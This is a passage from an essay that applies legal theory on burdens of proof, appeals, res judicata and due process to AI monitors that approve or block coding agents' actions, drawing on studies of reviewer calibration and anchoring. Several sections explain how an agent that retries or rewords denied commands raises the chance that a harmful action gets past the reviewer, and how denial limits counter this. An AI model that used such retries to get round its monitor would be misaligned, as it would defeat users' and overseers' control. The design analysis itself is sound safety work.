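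Whether the second stage is worth having also depends on how bad a missed harm is compared with a wrong block. In the example with 100,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 8,100 wrong blocks and lets through about ten more harmful actions. It is worthwhile unless a missed harm is more than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. If a wrong block wastes one minute, the threshold is 13 hours of lost work, and losing a live database could easily exceed that. By this calculation, some users should use the first stage alone and accept its many interruptions, as long as they keep auto mode on.

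### Effects on later behaviour

Kaplow's more fundamental objection is that the usual standards of proof take the cases before the court as given, even though the choice of standard also affects what people do beforehand. A lower standard deters more harmful acts because wrongdoers expect to be penalized more often. It also discourages harmless acts that look similar, because innocent people fear a mistaken penalty.

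Suppose a lower standard of proof raises the expected penalty for dumping waste from 100 to 110. It deters only the firms that gain between 100 and 110 from dumping. If each act of dumping does 300 worth of harm, society gains about 195 for each one prevented. The same change might also raise the expected penalty for harmless activity from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 for each firm that gives up the activity as a result. The best standard then depends on how many firms in each group the change would deter, which has almost nothing to do with whether a particular defendant is guilty.

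Allen and Stein answer that no court or legislature could collect this information. Trespass alone covers people who take a stroll, couples in parked cars and companies that dump toxic waste, and each would need its own standard of proof. People would also change their behaviour to exploit each standard once they knew it. Allen and Stein prefer to keep a high standard for criminal convictions and deter crime by adjusting the penalties, which costs much less.

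Kaplow himself supplies a simpler reply to his objection for cases where a reviewer blocks a command. He treats decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug, differently from penalties for past conduct. For decisions about future conduct, he recommends weighing the probability of harm and the consequences of each mistake, as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. An examiner should be surer that a driver is safe before letting them carry hazardous materials than before giving them an ordinary licence. A reviewer deciding whether a command may run is in much the same position, so the formula applies. Closing an account both prevents future harm and deters other users, so Kaplow's objection still has force there.

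Even for blocking, though, users can respond to a strict reviewer by turning it off. Trębacz and colleagues describe people who got frustrated by constant interruptions and switched to a mode with no enforced boundary. Suppose auto mode used only its first stage and missed 6.6% of the harmful actions it reviewed. If annoyed users then took 11% of all harmful actions out of review, the share that got through would be 11% plus 6.6% of the remaining 89%, or about 17%. That equals the full pipeline's miss rate, and the users who stayed would face about 20 times as many wrong blocks. So the case for using the first stage alone fails if even a modest share of users would leave.

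### Keeping the estimate apart from the decision

The formula requires a probability that depends only on the case. If a company decides that missed harms are ten times worse than it had thought, that should change the threshold but not the probability estimate for a particular command. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested whether AI reviewers keep their probability estimates separate from the threshold.

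The researchers collected 720 patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code, for 360 problems in real software projects. Each problem had one patch that had passed a set of automatic tests and one that had failed. Four AI reviewers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex, estimated the probability that a patch would fail and decided whether to accept it. They gave 15,792 responses in all.

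In the main test, each reviewer judged 400 patches twice, with different prompts. In the first prompt, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one were equally serious errors, and the threshold was 50%. In the second, accepting a bad patch was ten times as serious, and the matching threshold was about 9%. Everything else stayed the same, including the patch and a second model's warning or all-clear.

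The reviewers' estimates moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points. Some of this was ordinary variation, since a model can give a different number when it gets the same prompt twice. The researchers measured that variation in a smaller test with 40 repeated cases per reviewer. The figures are average shifts in percentage points:

| Reviewer | Main test | Smaller test, costs changed | Smaller test, same prompt repeated | Left over |
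|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 2.0 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 15.3 | 15.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 |

The remainder is much smaller than the headline figures, and for DeepSeek it could be zero. But random variation should raise estimates as often as it lowers them, and that isn't what happened. In a separate controlled test, the average risk estimates of every reviewer except Grok fell by 7 to 10 points under the stricter policy, which told them that accepting a bad patch was worse.

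The experiment can't establish why, but one clue is that Mistral often gave the threshold as its own estimate. In the controlled test, where the researchers set the warnings and all-clears themselves, Mistral reported exactly the threshold stated in the prompt in 37 of 80 cases with an all-clear. It reported that figure in none of 80 cases when the prompt didn't contain it. Mistral may have copied the number, or it may have first decided to reject the patch and then picked a probability to match.

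By contrast, the reviewers responded sensibly to information that should change an estimate. When the prompt said to assume that 10% of patches fail instead of 50%, their estimates fell by 9 to 24 points.

The distorted estimates led to bad decisions. Each problem had one good and one bad patch, so a reviewer that rejected everything would lose 1 point per problem for rejecting the good one. All four reviewers did worse than that under the stricter policy, losing between 1.4 and 3.7 points. When the researchers used software to apply the strict threshold to the estimates the reviewers had given under equal penalties, losses fell to between 1.0 and 1.13 points. All the reviewers except DeepSeek had usually applied the threshold correctly to their own estimates, so the bad decisions came mostly from the estimates themselves.

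GPT-5.5 had the most accurate estimates when the prompt did not mention costs, but it made the worst decisions under the strict policy. A developer who chose a reviewer only by the accuracy of its estimates would have missed this.

In the remedy that Kudum and colleagues tested, the reviewer estimates the risk without seeing any costs, and software then combines that estimate with the second model's score and applies the threshold. With equal costs, this method accepted 58–68% of the patches and reduced the loss by an average of 0.073 points per problem, compared with using the reviewer's adjusted estimates alone. When accepting a bad patch was ten times as costly, it rejected every patch, which avoided the reviewers' losses but doesn't require an AI model.

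The four reviewers' estimates were too weak to allow a better result. They scored between 0.22 and 0.25 on a common measure of error, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The strict threshold required more certainty than any of them could supply, as the Supreme Court feared in *Addington*.

Software was also better at combining evidence. In another test, the reviewers learned how reliable a warning was and had to revise their estimates. Calculating the new estimates in code was more accurate than the reviewers' own revisions in 11 of 12 comparisons. If a warning is right 80% of the time, for harmful and harmless cases alike, it multiplies the odds of failure by 80/20, or four. A patch with a 20% chance of failing has odds of one to four, so a warning raises them to one to one, or a 50% chance.

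The researchers changed the costs and the threshold together, so it is unclear which moved the estimates. Half of the patches were bad, probably a much higher share than a reviewer of ordinary commands would see. The reviewers also could not run the code. A developer should repeat the test on its own cases before assuming that its reviewer has the same fault.

In *Shannon v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court restated the principle that jurors should not consider the consequences of their verdict. They decide whether the defendant committed the crime, and in most cases a judge decides the sentence. A juror who knows that a conviction carries a very long sentence may start to doubt the evidence.

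Auto mode combines these questions in its first stage, where the prompt that asks for the verdict also includes the instruction to err toward blocking. The filter gives a yes or no rather than a probability, so Kudum and colleagues' results do not apply to it directly. But to make the filter stricter or looser, a developer would have to reword the instruction and measure both error rates again. If the filter gave a stable probability and the threshold were set in code, the developer could change one number and recalculate the error rates from stored estimates. Anyone who later examined a decision could also see whether the reviewer had misjudged the facts or the company had chosen a bad threshold.

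### Who bears the burden of proof

A court also needs a rule for who loses if the evidence falls short. This rule, called the burden of proof, has two parts. The side with the burden of production must offer some evidence or lose at once. The side with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence as a whole does not meet the required standard.

The law places these burdens differently for different activities. As Kaplow notes, people may not drive until they get permission, but they may go about their lives unless the state justifies committing them to a hospital. Auto mode treats an agent's own choices more like driving, presuming them unauthorised until the user approves them. This presumption applies only after the reviewer finds that an action matches a block rule. Similarly, in federal criminal trials, prosecutors must first prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, but a defendant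 who pleads insanity must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

This division helps explain most of the misses Anthropic examined, in which auto mode's reviewer found the offence but accepted the defence of consent on weak evidence. A separate, higher standard for consent might reduce these errors, but it would also mean more questions for the user.

The agent can't meet the burden itself, because auto mode hides its explanations from the reviewer. That resembles what Allen and Stein call a tactical burden. A criminal defendant formally has nothing to prove, but one who offers no alternative to the prosecution's story runs a higher risk of conviction. Putting the burden on a coding agent's user makes sense, because the user knows what they meant and can settle the matter with one specific message. An agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask, so its user should give specific permissions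 before leaving.

When OpenAI's monitoring stops a conversation, the developer has to work out whether anything went wrong. OpenAI advises developers to keep the agent's tool calls and their own records to help with this, but it tells them at most what category of concern caused the flag. Leaving the investigation to the developer is reasonable while a task is paused, but harder to defend when the conversation can't resume, because showing that the agent did nothing wrong won't restore it.

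Someone also has to decide what happens when the reviewer gives no usable answer, such as when it times out or the software can't read its reply. If the reviewer was checking an irreversible action, the software should block the action and ask the user. If it was deciding whether to close an account as a penalty, the account should stay open, because the company has the transcripts and is the one seeking to act.

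## Appeals and second reviews

Even a reviewer with a well-chosen threshold will block some harmless commands and let some harmful ones through. Courts make mistakes too, so they let the losing side appeal to a higher court. This can take fewer resources than making every trial more careful, but only if the people who appeal are mainly those whose cases were wrongly decided.

### Why appeals can correct errors cheaply

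The standard economic account of appeals is Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). People who lose a case often know whether the court got it wrong. If only those with a real grievance appeal, the higher court hears few cases, and errors are common among them.

Let R<sub>c</sub> be a loser's expected gain from an appeal if the court made an error, R<sub>n</sub> the expected gain if it didn't, and c the cost of appealing. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment*, shows that losers appeal when the court made an error, and don't otherwise, if R<sub>c</sub> > c > R<sub>n</sub>.

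Suppose winning an appeal is worth $10,000, and the higher court reverses 70% of wrong decisions and 20% of right ones. An appeal is then worth $7,000 on average to someone the court judged wrongly and $2,000 to someone it judged correctly. If appealing costs $4,000, only people judged wrongly will appeal. If it costs $1,000, both groups will appeal, but a $3,000 fee would deter those judged correctly. If it costs $8,000, nobody will appeal, but a $4,000 state subsidy would make appealing worthwhile only for those judged wrongly.

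The economist Edward Schwartz objected that if mainly people with good cases appeal, a judge who understood this would take the appeal itself as proof of an error. But if judges reversed every decision on that basis, people with bad cases would start appealing too. Shavell answered that judges base their decisions on what happened at trial. The teachers of civil procedure he consulted agreed that it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason for reversing. A second AI reviewer needs the same restraint, because a repeated request is poor evidence of whether the first decision was right.

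For appeals to sort wrong decisions from correct ones, the losing side must also know whether the decision was wrong. A programmer who wanted the shared branches deleted knows that the reviewer made a mistake in blocking the deletion. An agent that misread the request doesn't know that the reviewer was right, so it will try again as readily as one that read the request correctly.

### When asking again costs almost nothing

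A coding agent can appeal a denial in seconds by submitting another request, and it faces no penalty if it loses. In Shavell's terms, the cost of appealing, c, is close to zero and below R<sub>n</sub>, so the agent may resubmit every denied request. Each resubmission gives a harmful request another chance of approval.

Auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's test. If the reviewer's errors were independent from one attempt to the next, the chance that a harmful request got through at least once would be:

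- one attempt: 17%
- two attempts: 1 − 0.83² = 31%
- three attempts: 1 − 0.83³ = 43%
- ten attempts: 1 − 0.83¹⁰ = 84%

Assuming that the reviewer's errors are independent overstates the risk when an agent repeats an identical request, because a model reading the same text twice tends to make the same mistake. But a denied agent usually tries a different command, and each new version gives the reviewer a partly new chance to err. The true error rate over three attempts is probably between 17% and 43%, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published it.

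Retries also let harmless actions through. In the earlier illustration with 100,000 actions, auto mode blocked about 400 harmless actions and 83 harmful ones. If the agent retried each of these once, and the errors were independent, the reviewer would allow about 398 of the harmless actions and 14 of the harmful ones, or 28 harmless actions for each harmful one. Retries are worthwhile at that ratio if a missed harm is ten times as bad as a wrong block, but not if the harm is two days of lost work and a wrong block wastes a minute.

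Courts would have the same problem if people could sue over the same debt ten times, since even a bad claim might win once. Under the rule of res judicata, a party that has lost a case can't bring the same claim again, even with a new legal theory. American prosecutors can't try someone again for the same offence after an acquittal. Courts reopen some civil cases for new evidence, but usually only if the party could not have found it in time with reasonable diligence.

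A similar rule would suit agents. A denial would cover the outcome the agent was seeking, however it worded the command, and only new information would reopen the question, such as a specific message from the user or a software check confirming that all the branches are already part of the main project. An agent with a good case can often supply such information easily, while one with a bad case can't, so the requirement helps separate good cases from bad ones, as a fee does in court.

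### Appeals that only one side can bring

The possibility of appeal can improve decisions even when nobody appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models a biased judge who knows what each side would gain from an appeal. If the correct award is $50,000 and an appeal costs either side $5,000, neither side will appeal an award between $45,000 and $55,000, so the judge stays in that range, however biased.

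If only one side can appeal, the threat of appeal discourages only errors against that side. Shavell's example is the American Social Security system, where an applicant can contest a refusal but has no reason to contest a generous award.

Review of agents has the same gap. An agent can try again after a denial, but nobody appeals an approval. For example, a colleague doesn't know that a reviewer is about to let an agent delete a branch containing their work, and an appeal may be pointless by the time they find out.

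Auto mode also has this gap. Its second stage considers only the actions that the first stage would block, so it can release a harmful action but can't catch one that the first stage missed.

Fear of reversal may influence a judge but not a model, though a developer can use successful appeals to train the model or rewrite its instructions. If only denials can be appealed, every correction will train the reviewer to deny less. The developer therefore also needs to find wrong approvals, for example through random audits or from approved actions that users had to undo. Shavell found that audits are in theory more expensive than appeals, because the threat of an appeal can be enough to influence an adjudicator, while an audit has to take place to have any effect. Appeals lose that advantage when approvals can't be appealed.

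### Fresh and deferential review

A higher court can decide a question for itself or give weight to the first decision. American appeals courts normally decide questions of law afresh, which lawyers call de novo review. They defer more on facts and overturn a trial judge's findings only if they are clearly erroneous.

In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge found that a city had refused to hire a woman because of her sex. An appeals court weighed the evidence again and reversed. The Supreme Court restored the original finding, because a trial judge who chooses between two reasonable views of the evidence has not made a clear error. It pointed out that trial judges see the witnesses, have more practice at finding facts, and have already done work that would take a lot of effort to repeat.

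The reasons for deferring to a first decision are weak for AI reviewers. A second model can read the same record as the first, and running it costs little. The main exception is a check that the first reviewer made when the files or servers were in a different state. In that case the second reviewer should receive the result of the check, but it has no reason to defer to the first reviewer's verdict.

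Auto mode's second stage comes close to fresh review. According to Anthropic, it receives the same input as the first stage except for the final instruction. Other systems pass along the first reviewer's score, often just because it is in the case's metadata. The second review may then be deferential without anyone intending it.

### What an earlier score does to a second reviewer

People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. This is called anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers do the same.

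The researchers set 20 tasks in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had a model write one reasonably good answer to each. Eight other models scored these answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The reviewers saw the answer alone, with a note that it was a revision, or with a note that included the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers chose that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the answer.

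About 185,000 of the 192,000 attempted evaluations produced a usable score. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given a note with the earlier score. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Two of the seven lowered their scores only slightly, and the eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear effect. Code review was the least affected task.

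Whether a second reviewer sees an earlier score may matter more than what that score is. On one writing task, GPT-4.1's scores fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarising task, though, a lower earlier score reduced its rating more.

The second experiment used real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had labelled 441 messages, and the system's original classifier had been right about only half of them. GPT-4.1 reviewed the same messages, first without any earlier label and then with a wrong one. The wrong label was the classifier's own if it had mislabelled the message, and otherwise the researchers made one up.

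| Original classifier | Messages | Right on fresh review | Right after seeing a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 222 | 48 (21.6%) | 25 (11.3%) |
| Right | 219 | 167 (76.3%) | 150 (68.5%) |

The wrong label therefore prevented 48% of the corrections a fresh review would have made. Of the 167 messages GPT-4.1 had judged correctly by itself, it changed 17 (10.18%) to the wrong label it was shown.

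A second reviewer that is no more accurate than the first is useful only if the cases that reach it are mostly mistakes. Based on the fresh reviews, having GPT-4.1 review all 441 messages would have corrected 48 mistakes and introduced 52, a net increase of four. If only the 222 wrongly judged senders had appealed, it would have corrected the same 48 and introduced none.

Two simple remedies had mixed results. Telling the model to ignore the earlier result eliminated the average loss of accuracy in the second row of the table, but it didn't reduce the drop in scores on the one scoring task where the researchers tried it. Asking the model to reason step by step made that drop larger. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of errors corrected on fresh review to 37%, but it also made the model less accurate on messages that the classifier had judged correctly.

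The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number, because the two always appeared together. The sample of 20 texts is also small, and the models are older than those in use now. Still, the newer models that Brown and colleagues tested were also swayed by notes about an earlier verdict, so the problem probably persists.

The surest remedy is to withhold the first verdict from the second reviewer, along with its score or stated confidence, the number of earlier attempts, and any label that marks the case as an appeal. The reviewer still needs everything relevant to the action itself, including any permission the user gave after the first denial.

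### Denials, retries and overrides in three systems

Anthropic and OpenAI handle denials in quite different ways:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | OpenAI's misalignment monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given | Yes, to the agent | Yes, to the agent | At most a category, to the developer |
| What the agent may do next | Look for a safer path | Look for a safer path or ask the user | Nothing in that conversation |
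| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in total | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The first one can stop the conversation |
| What the limit triggers | A person takes over approvals | The agent's turn ends | Does not apply |
| User override | A specific instruction, except for hard denies | One retry of one exact action, which the reviewer checks again | No general way to resume |

In both auto mode and Codex, the agent is instructed not to work around a denial. OpenAI's instruction for Codex is more detailed and forbids pursuing the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. This resembles res judicata, which also covers the claim and not just its wording. The limits on denials still matter because an agent may not follow the instruction.

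Three denials in a row are strong evidence that something is wrong. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it will almost never block three harmless actions in a row. When it does, a single misunderstanding probably caused all three denials, and a person can clear it up.

The longer limits differ more. At the same error rate, an agent doing only harmless work would reach auto mode's 20 denials after about 5,000 reviewed actions, so the limit can interrupt a harmless session. Codex's limit corresponds to a denial rate of 20%, which harmless work is very unlikely to reach. But it doesn't cap total denials, so it is weaker against an agent that keeps trying prohibited actions at a low rate.

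Codex handles timeouts separately. It tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show the action was unsafe, just as a court that runs out of time has not ruled against anyone.

In Codex, the user can pick one recent denial and approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then sees the approval and decides again, and it can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action. This is closer to reopening a case for new evidence than to an appeal, because the reviewer now has proof of the user's consent. The approval is also a sensible exception to the rule against showing the reviewer a case's history, because it bears directly on whether the action is authorised.

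OpenAI's misalignment monitoring offers much less. When it stops a conversation, OpenAI tells the developer's software not to retry automatically and to show the available information to whoever is responsible for the task. That information can lack even the category of concern, for example when OpenAI has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

A person at the customer's company can receive a detailed explanation that is kept from the agent, since an agent trying to get around a monitor could learn from it. OpenAI could also let that person request a fresh review, with the task resuming if the review finds nothing wrong. This would correct mistakes without giving the agent another attempt.

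### Whether a person is a better court of appeal

Auto mode hands over to a person when its limits run out, which assumes that the person will judge better than the model. Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers is discouraging, since they stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
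|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the testers stopped only six, or 5%. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. A person who reviewed the commands auto mode approved would therefore stop few of them.

A person who hears appeals reviews the commands that auto mode blocked. The testers approved 800 of 937 such commands, or 85%. If users overruled denials at that rate, they would undo most of the reviewer's correct blocks.

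However, the testers weren't hearing appeals, because they saw what looked like another routine prompt, with no sign that a reviewer had objected. The study has other limits. Anthropic, which sells the product that came out ahead, ran the study through a research vendor and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they had no work of their own to lose. Anthropic also didn't publish how many harmless commands each side refused in the study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have stopped all the dangerous ones.

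The commands were also clearly dangerous, while auto mode's typical misses involve doubt about what the user agreed to. Users have an advantage in those cases because they know what they meant, knowledge that a tester with an assigned task lacked.

Contested cases may get more attention because they are rare. The testers refused less often as they received more prompts, and appeals would be much rarer than prompts. In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review cut interruptions from 720 to three. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a denial. An appeal might also get the kind of scrutiny that users already give to plans for whole tasks.

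A person who pays attention can still decide badly. A stated reason for a denial may help them see the danger, or it may anchor them as an earlier score anchors a model. Someone who wants to finish work may also dismiss a correct warning, as Anthropic's human reviewers sometimes did with flags on training tasks. A direct test would give two groups the same mix of dangerous and harmless commands, presented to one group as ordinary prompts and to the other as appeals against a denial.

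Human review is expensive, so a cheaper review could come first. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) notes that about three-quarters of American appeals fail, and proposes letting losing parties choose between a full appeal and a quick preliminary review. In his example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary review shows whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%.

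If a case has a 25% chance of reversal, a full appeal has an expected benefit of $62,500 but loses $37,500 on average after costs. A preliminary review finds a strong case 18.75% of the time, and a full appeal is then worth $125,000 after its costs. The preliminary review is therefore worth about $23,400 on average, or $3,400 more than it costs. On these figures, it is the best choice when the chance of reversal is between about 23% and 69%. Weaker cases should end without further review, and stronger ones should go directly to a full appeal.

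For agents, a fresh model could give the preliminary review and a person could hear the full appeal. Users who are sure a block was mistaken should be able to skip the preliminary review.

### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The largest test of appeals against automated decisions comes from social media and online shops. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives their users three rights:

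1. Under Article 17, a company that restricts a user's content or account must say why. It must give the facts it relied on and the law or contract term it applied, and say whether it used automated means.
2. Under Article 20, an online platform must offer a free internal complaint procedure for at least six months after the decision. It may not decide these complaints by automated means alone.
3. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body. Its decision doesn't bind the platform.

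Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT became a very large online search engine under the Act in August 2026. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, so that designation alone doesn't give these rights of appeal to someone whose ChatGPT account OpenAI has closed.

Article 17 requires much more than the category given in OpenAI's alerts to developers. Giving reasons also helps filter out weak appeals, because people can't tell whether they have grounds for an appeal unless they know which rule they allegedly broke.

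The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users had appealed internally. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates from the largest platforms' own reports that in the second half of 2025 they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't report the outcomes.

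Maynard calls the reversal rate the nearest thing to a self-graded error rate, but it is a poor one because the users who complain are not a random sample. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. If 30% of the wrongly judged users complain and 1% of the others do, it will receive 6,000 justified complaints and 9,800 unjustified ones. A perfect second review would reverse 38% of the disputed decisions, although only 2% of all decisions were wrong.

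Now suppose the platform gets 20% of its decisions wrong, and that 10% of people affected by wrong decisions complain, as do 4% of those affected by correct ones. It will receive 20,000 justified complaints and 32,000 unjustified ones, so the reversal rate is 38% again, although the platform makes ten times as many mistakes.

The success rate also depends on who complains. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites tests by HateAid, a group that opposes online hate. The group's internal complaints to platforms succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% of the time in 2025, far below the platforms' overall figures.

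Outside bodies seem to find even more mistakes. Maynard reports that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes these bodies decided in the second half of 2025, but many of those losses may not show that the platform's original decision was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions by one such body between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the user won by default because the platform didn't supply the content. Where the reviewers could see the content, they overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions.

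The problem of missing content was worst for suspended accounts. Users sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but it saw the relevant content in fewer than 150 and overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. A user who wins by default because the content is missing often gains little, since the platform can ignore the decision. An appeal against an automated reviewer would fail in the same way if the company had deleted the transcript or refused to hand it over.

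The Act fixes the one-sided appeals that Shavell described by letting people challenge a platform's decision to leave a post up as well as its decision to take one down. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of the decisions to leave content up and 52% of the decisions to remove it. These rates partly reflect which cases were appealed, because advocacy groups submitted many of the complaints about content left up and chose which posts to report. A comparable right for agents' work would let the owner of a deleted branch challenge the approval of the deletion. The challenge couldn't undo the deletion, but it could correct the reviewer's rules.

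Fees were supposed to discourage weak cases. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that influenced the Act. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation. Access to an outside body made the platforms' decisions more accurate under two conditions: the body's decisions were binding, and users paid a substantial fee that they got back only if they won. The current system meets neither condition.

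A refundable fee separates strong appeals from weak ones better than an ordinary fee. If wrongly judged users win 80% of their appeals and everyone else wins 20%, a €5 fee refunded to winners costs a wrongly judged user €1 on average and anyone else €4. Inconvenience works less well because nobody gets the time back, so it burdens people with good and bad complaints equally. For example, Facebook and Instagram users needed 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content until the European Commission intervened, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

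The final law allows outside bodies to charge users a small fee, but none of the eleven now does. Users can choose between bodies, so a body that charges loses cases to those that don't. The Irish body announced a €5 fee but never collected it, and the Hungarian body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues warn that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They work with a group of platforms, and platforms pay for these disputes whether they win or lose. Outside disputes are still rare, at about one for every 3,000 internal complaints, but Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025.

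Platforms can also suspend people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube. YouTube also reversed its decision in the smallest share of complaints among the large services Maynard lists. It may attract unusually many baseless complaints or be unusually reluctant to admit mistakes, and we can't tell which from its own figures.

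The limits on denials in auto mode and Codex work rather like a refundable fee. An agent uses up part of its allowance only when the reviewer turns it down, so a successful retry leaves the allowance unchanged. Unlike the outside bodies in Europe, the software that counts denials doesn't have to compete for the agent's business.

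## How much procedure to give when there are millions of decisions

Second reviews, opposing arguments and appeals take time and money, so a company that reviews millions of actions can't give each one all the procedure a court would. American courts have a test for how much procedure is enough that comes from a dispute over disability payments.

### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled. He disagreed by letter, but the agency's decision stood and his payments stopped. He had a right to a hearing afterwards, but the decision typically came more than a year after payments ended. Eldridge argued that the Constitution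 entitled him to a hearing before his payments stopped, as the Supreme Court had held for people on welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), six justices ruled against him and two dissented. The majority said that the procedure due to a person depends on three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of an added safeguard;
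3. the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would require.

The Court thought Eldridge's interest was smaller than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits were not based on need and he would receive back payments if he won. It also expected a hearing to add little accuracy, because these cases depended mostly on written medical reports and seldom on a witness's honesty. The cost would be substantial, since nearly everyone would ask for a hearing if payments continued until it took place.

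The two sides disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Hearings reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed after a failed reconsideration. Counting corrections made at either stage, the agency reversed 12.2% of all denials, or 3.3% if those made during its quicker reconsideration are excluded. The Court treated these figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal.

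### Pricing an extra review stage

The Court did not write its test as a formula, but the test works as an inequality. Let S again be the harm from a wrong sanction and R the harm from a wrong release. Let a be the amount by which a safeguard lowers the probability of a wrong sanction, b the amount by which it lowers the probability of a wrong release, and c its cost per case. The safeguard is worth adding if:

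a × S + b × R > c

If the safeguard releases more harmful cases than before, b is negative.

Suppose a provider suspends accounts on a reviewer's verdict and is considering a second review of every suspension. All these figures are assumptions:

- Of every 100 suspensions, 20 are wrong.
- The second review lifts ten of the wrong suspensions and two of the correct ones.
- A wrong suspension costs the user $200, and a wrong release costs other people $500.

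The gain per case is 0.10 × $200 − 0.02 × $500, or $10. A second model that costs five cents a case is worth it, while a human reviewer who costs $15 and is no more accurate isn't. If the user runs a business through the account and a wrong suspension costs $2,000, the gain rises to $190 and the human reviewer is worth paying for. But if a wrong release costs more than $1,000 and a wrong suspension only $200, the second review does more harm than good even if it is free.

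The amount of procedure that seems justified depends on who estimates the harm from a wrong suspension. The provider pays for the review while the user suffers the harm, so the provider has a reason to underestimate it. In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Court gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgment that their procedures were fair, because Congress had put them in charge of the programme. An AI company has no such mandate, and usually no court checks its estimate.

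### Whether fairness should have a price

Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that the majority was speculating when it called Eldridge's loss limited. Back payments would not have made up for what happened after his benefits stopped. Eldridge lost his home to foreclosure and the family's furniture was repossessed, so he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

Soon after the decision, Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected more broadly that the test values procedure almost entirely for its accuracy. He argued that it leaves out dignity and equality, which estimates of error rates don't measure.

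The usual reply is that a safeguard takes money and staff time even if people refuse to put a price on it. As the Court pointed out, money spent on hearings for people who probably don't qualify may come out of the benefits of people who do. A company with a fixed number of human reviewers faces the same choice, because reviewing trivial blocks leaves them less time for suspended accounts.

This reply is persuasive about how much procedure to give, but less so about whether to give any. The Court itself required at least notice of the case and an opportunity to meet it. Brennan's facts are also better evidence that the majority misjudged the harm than that harms shouldn't be weighed at all. For automated review, a sensible compromise is to guarantee notice and a chance to respond to any person who faces a sanction, and to use the inequality to decide on any further procedure. For a blocked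 command, the inequality can determine nearly all of the procedure.

### What mass adjudication has in common with automated review

The Social Security Administration and similar agencies decide enormous numbers of cases under standard rules, mostly from written files and without opposing lawyers. Scholars call this mass adjudication, and they have long doubted that better hearings are the best way to improve it. Mass adjudication is more like automated review than a trial is.

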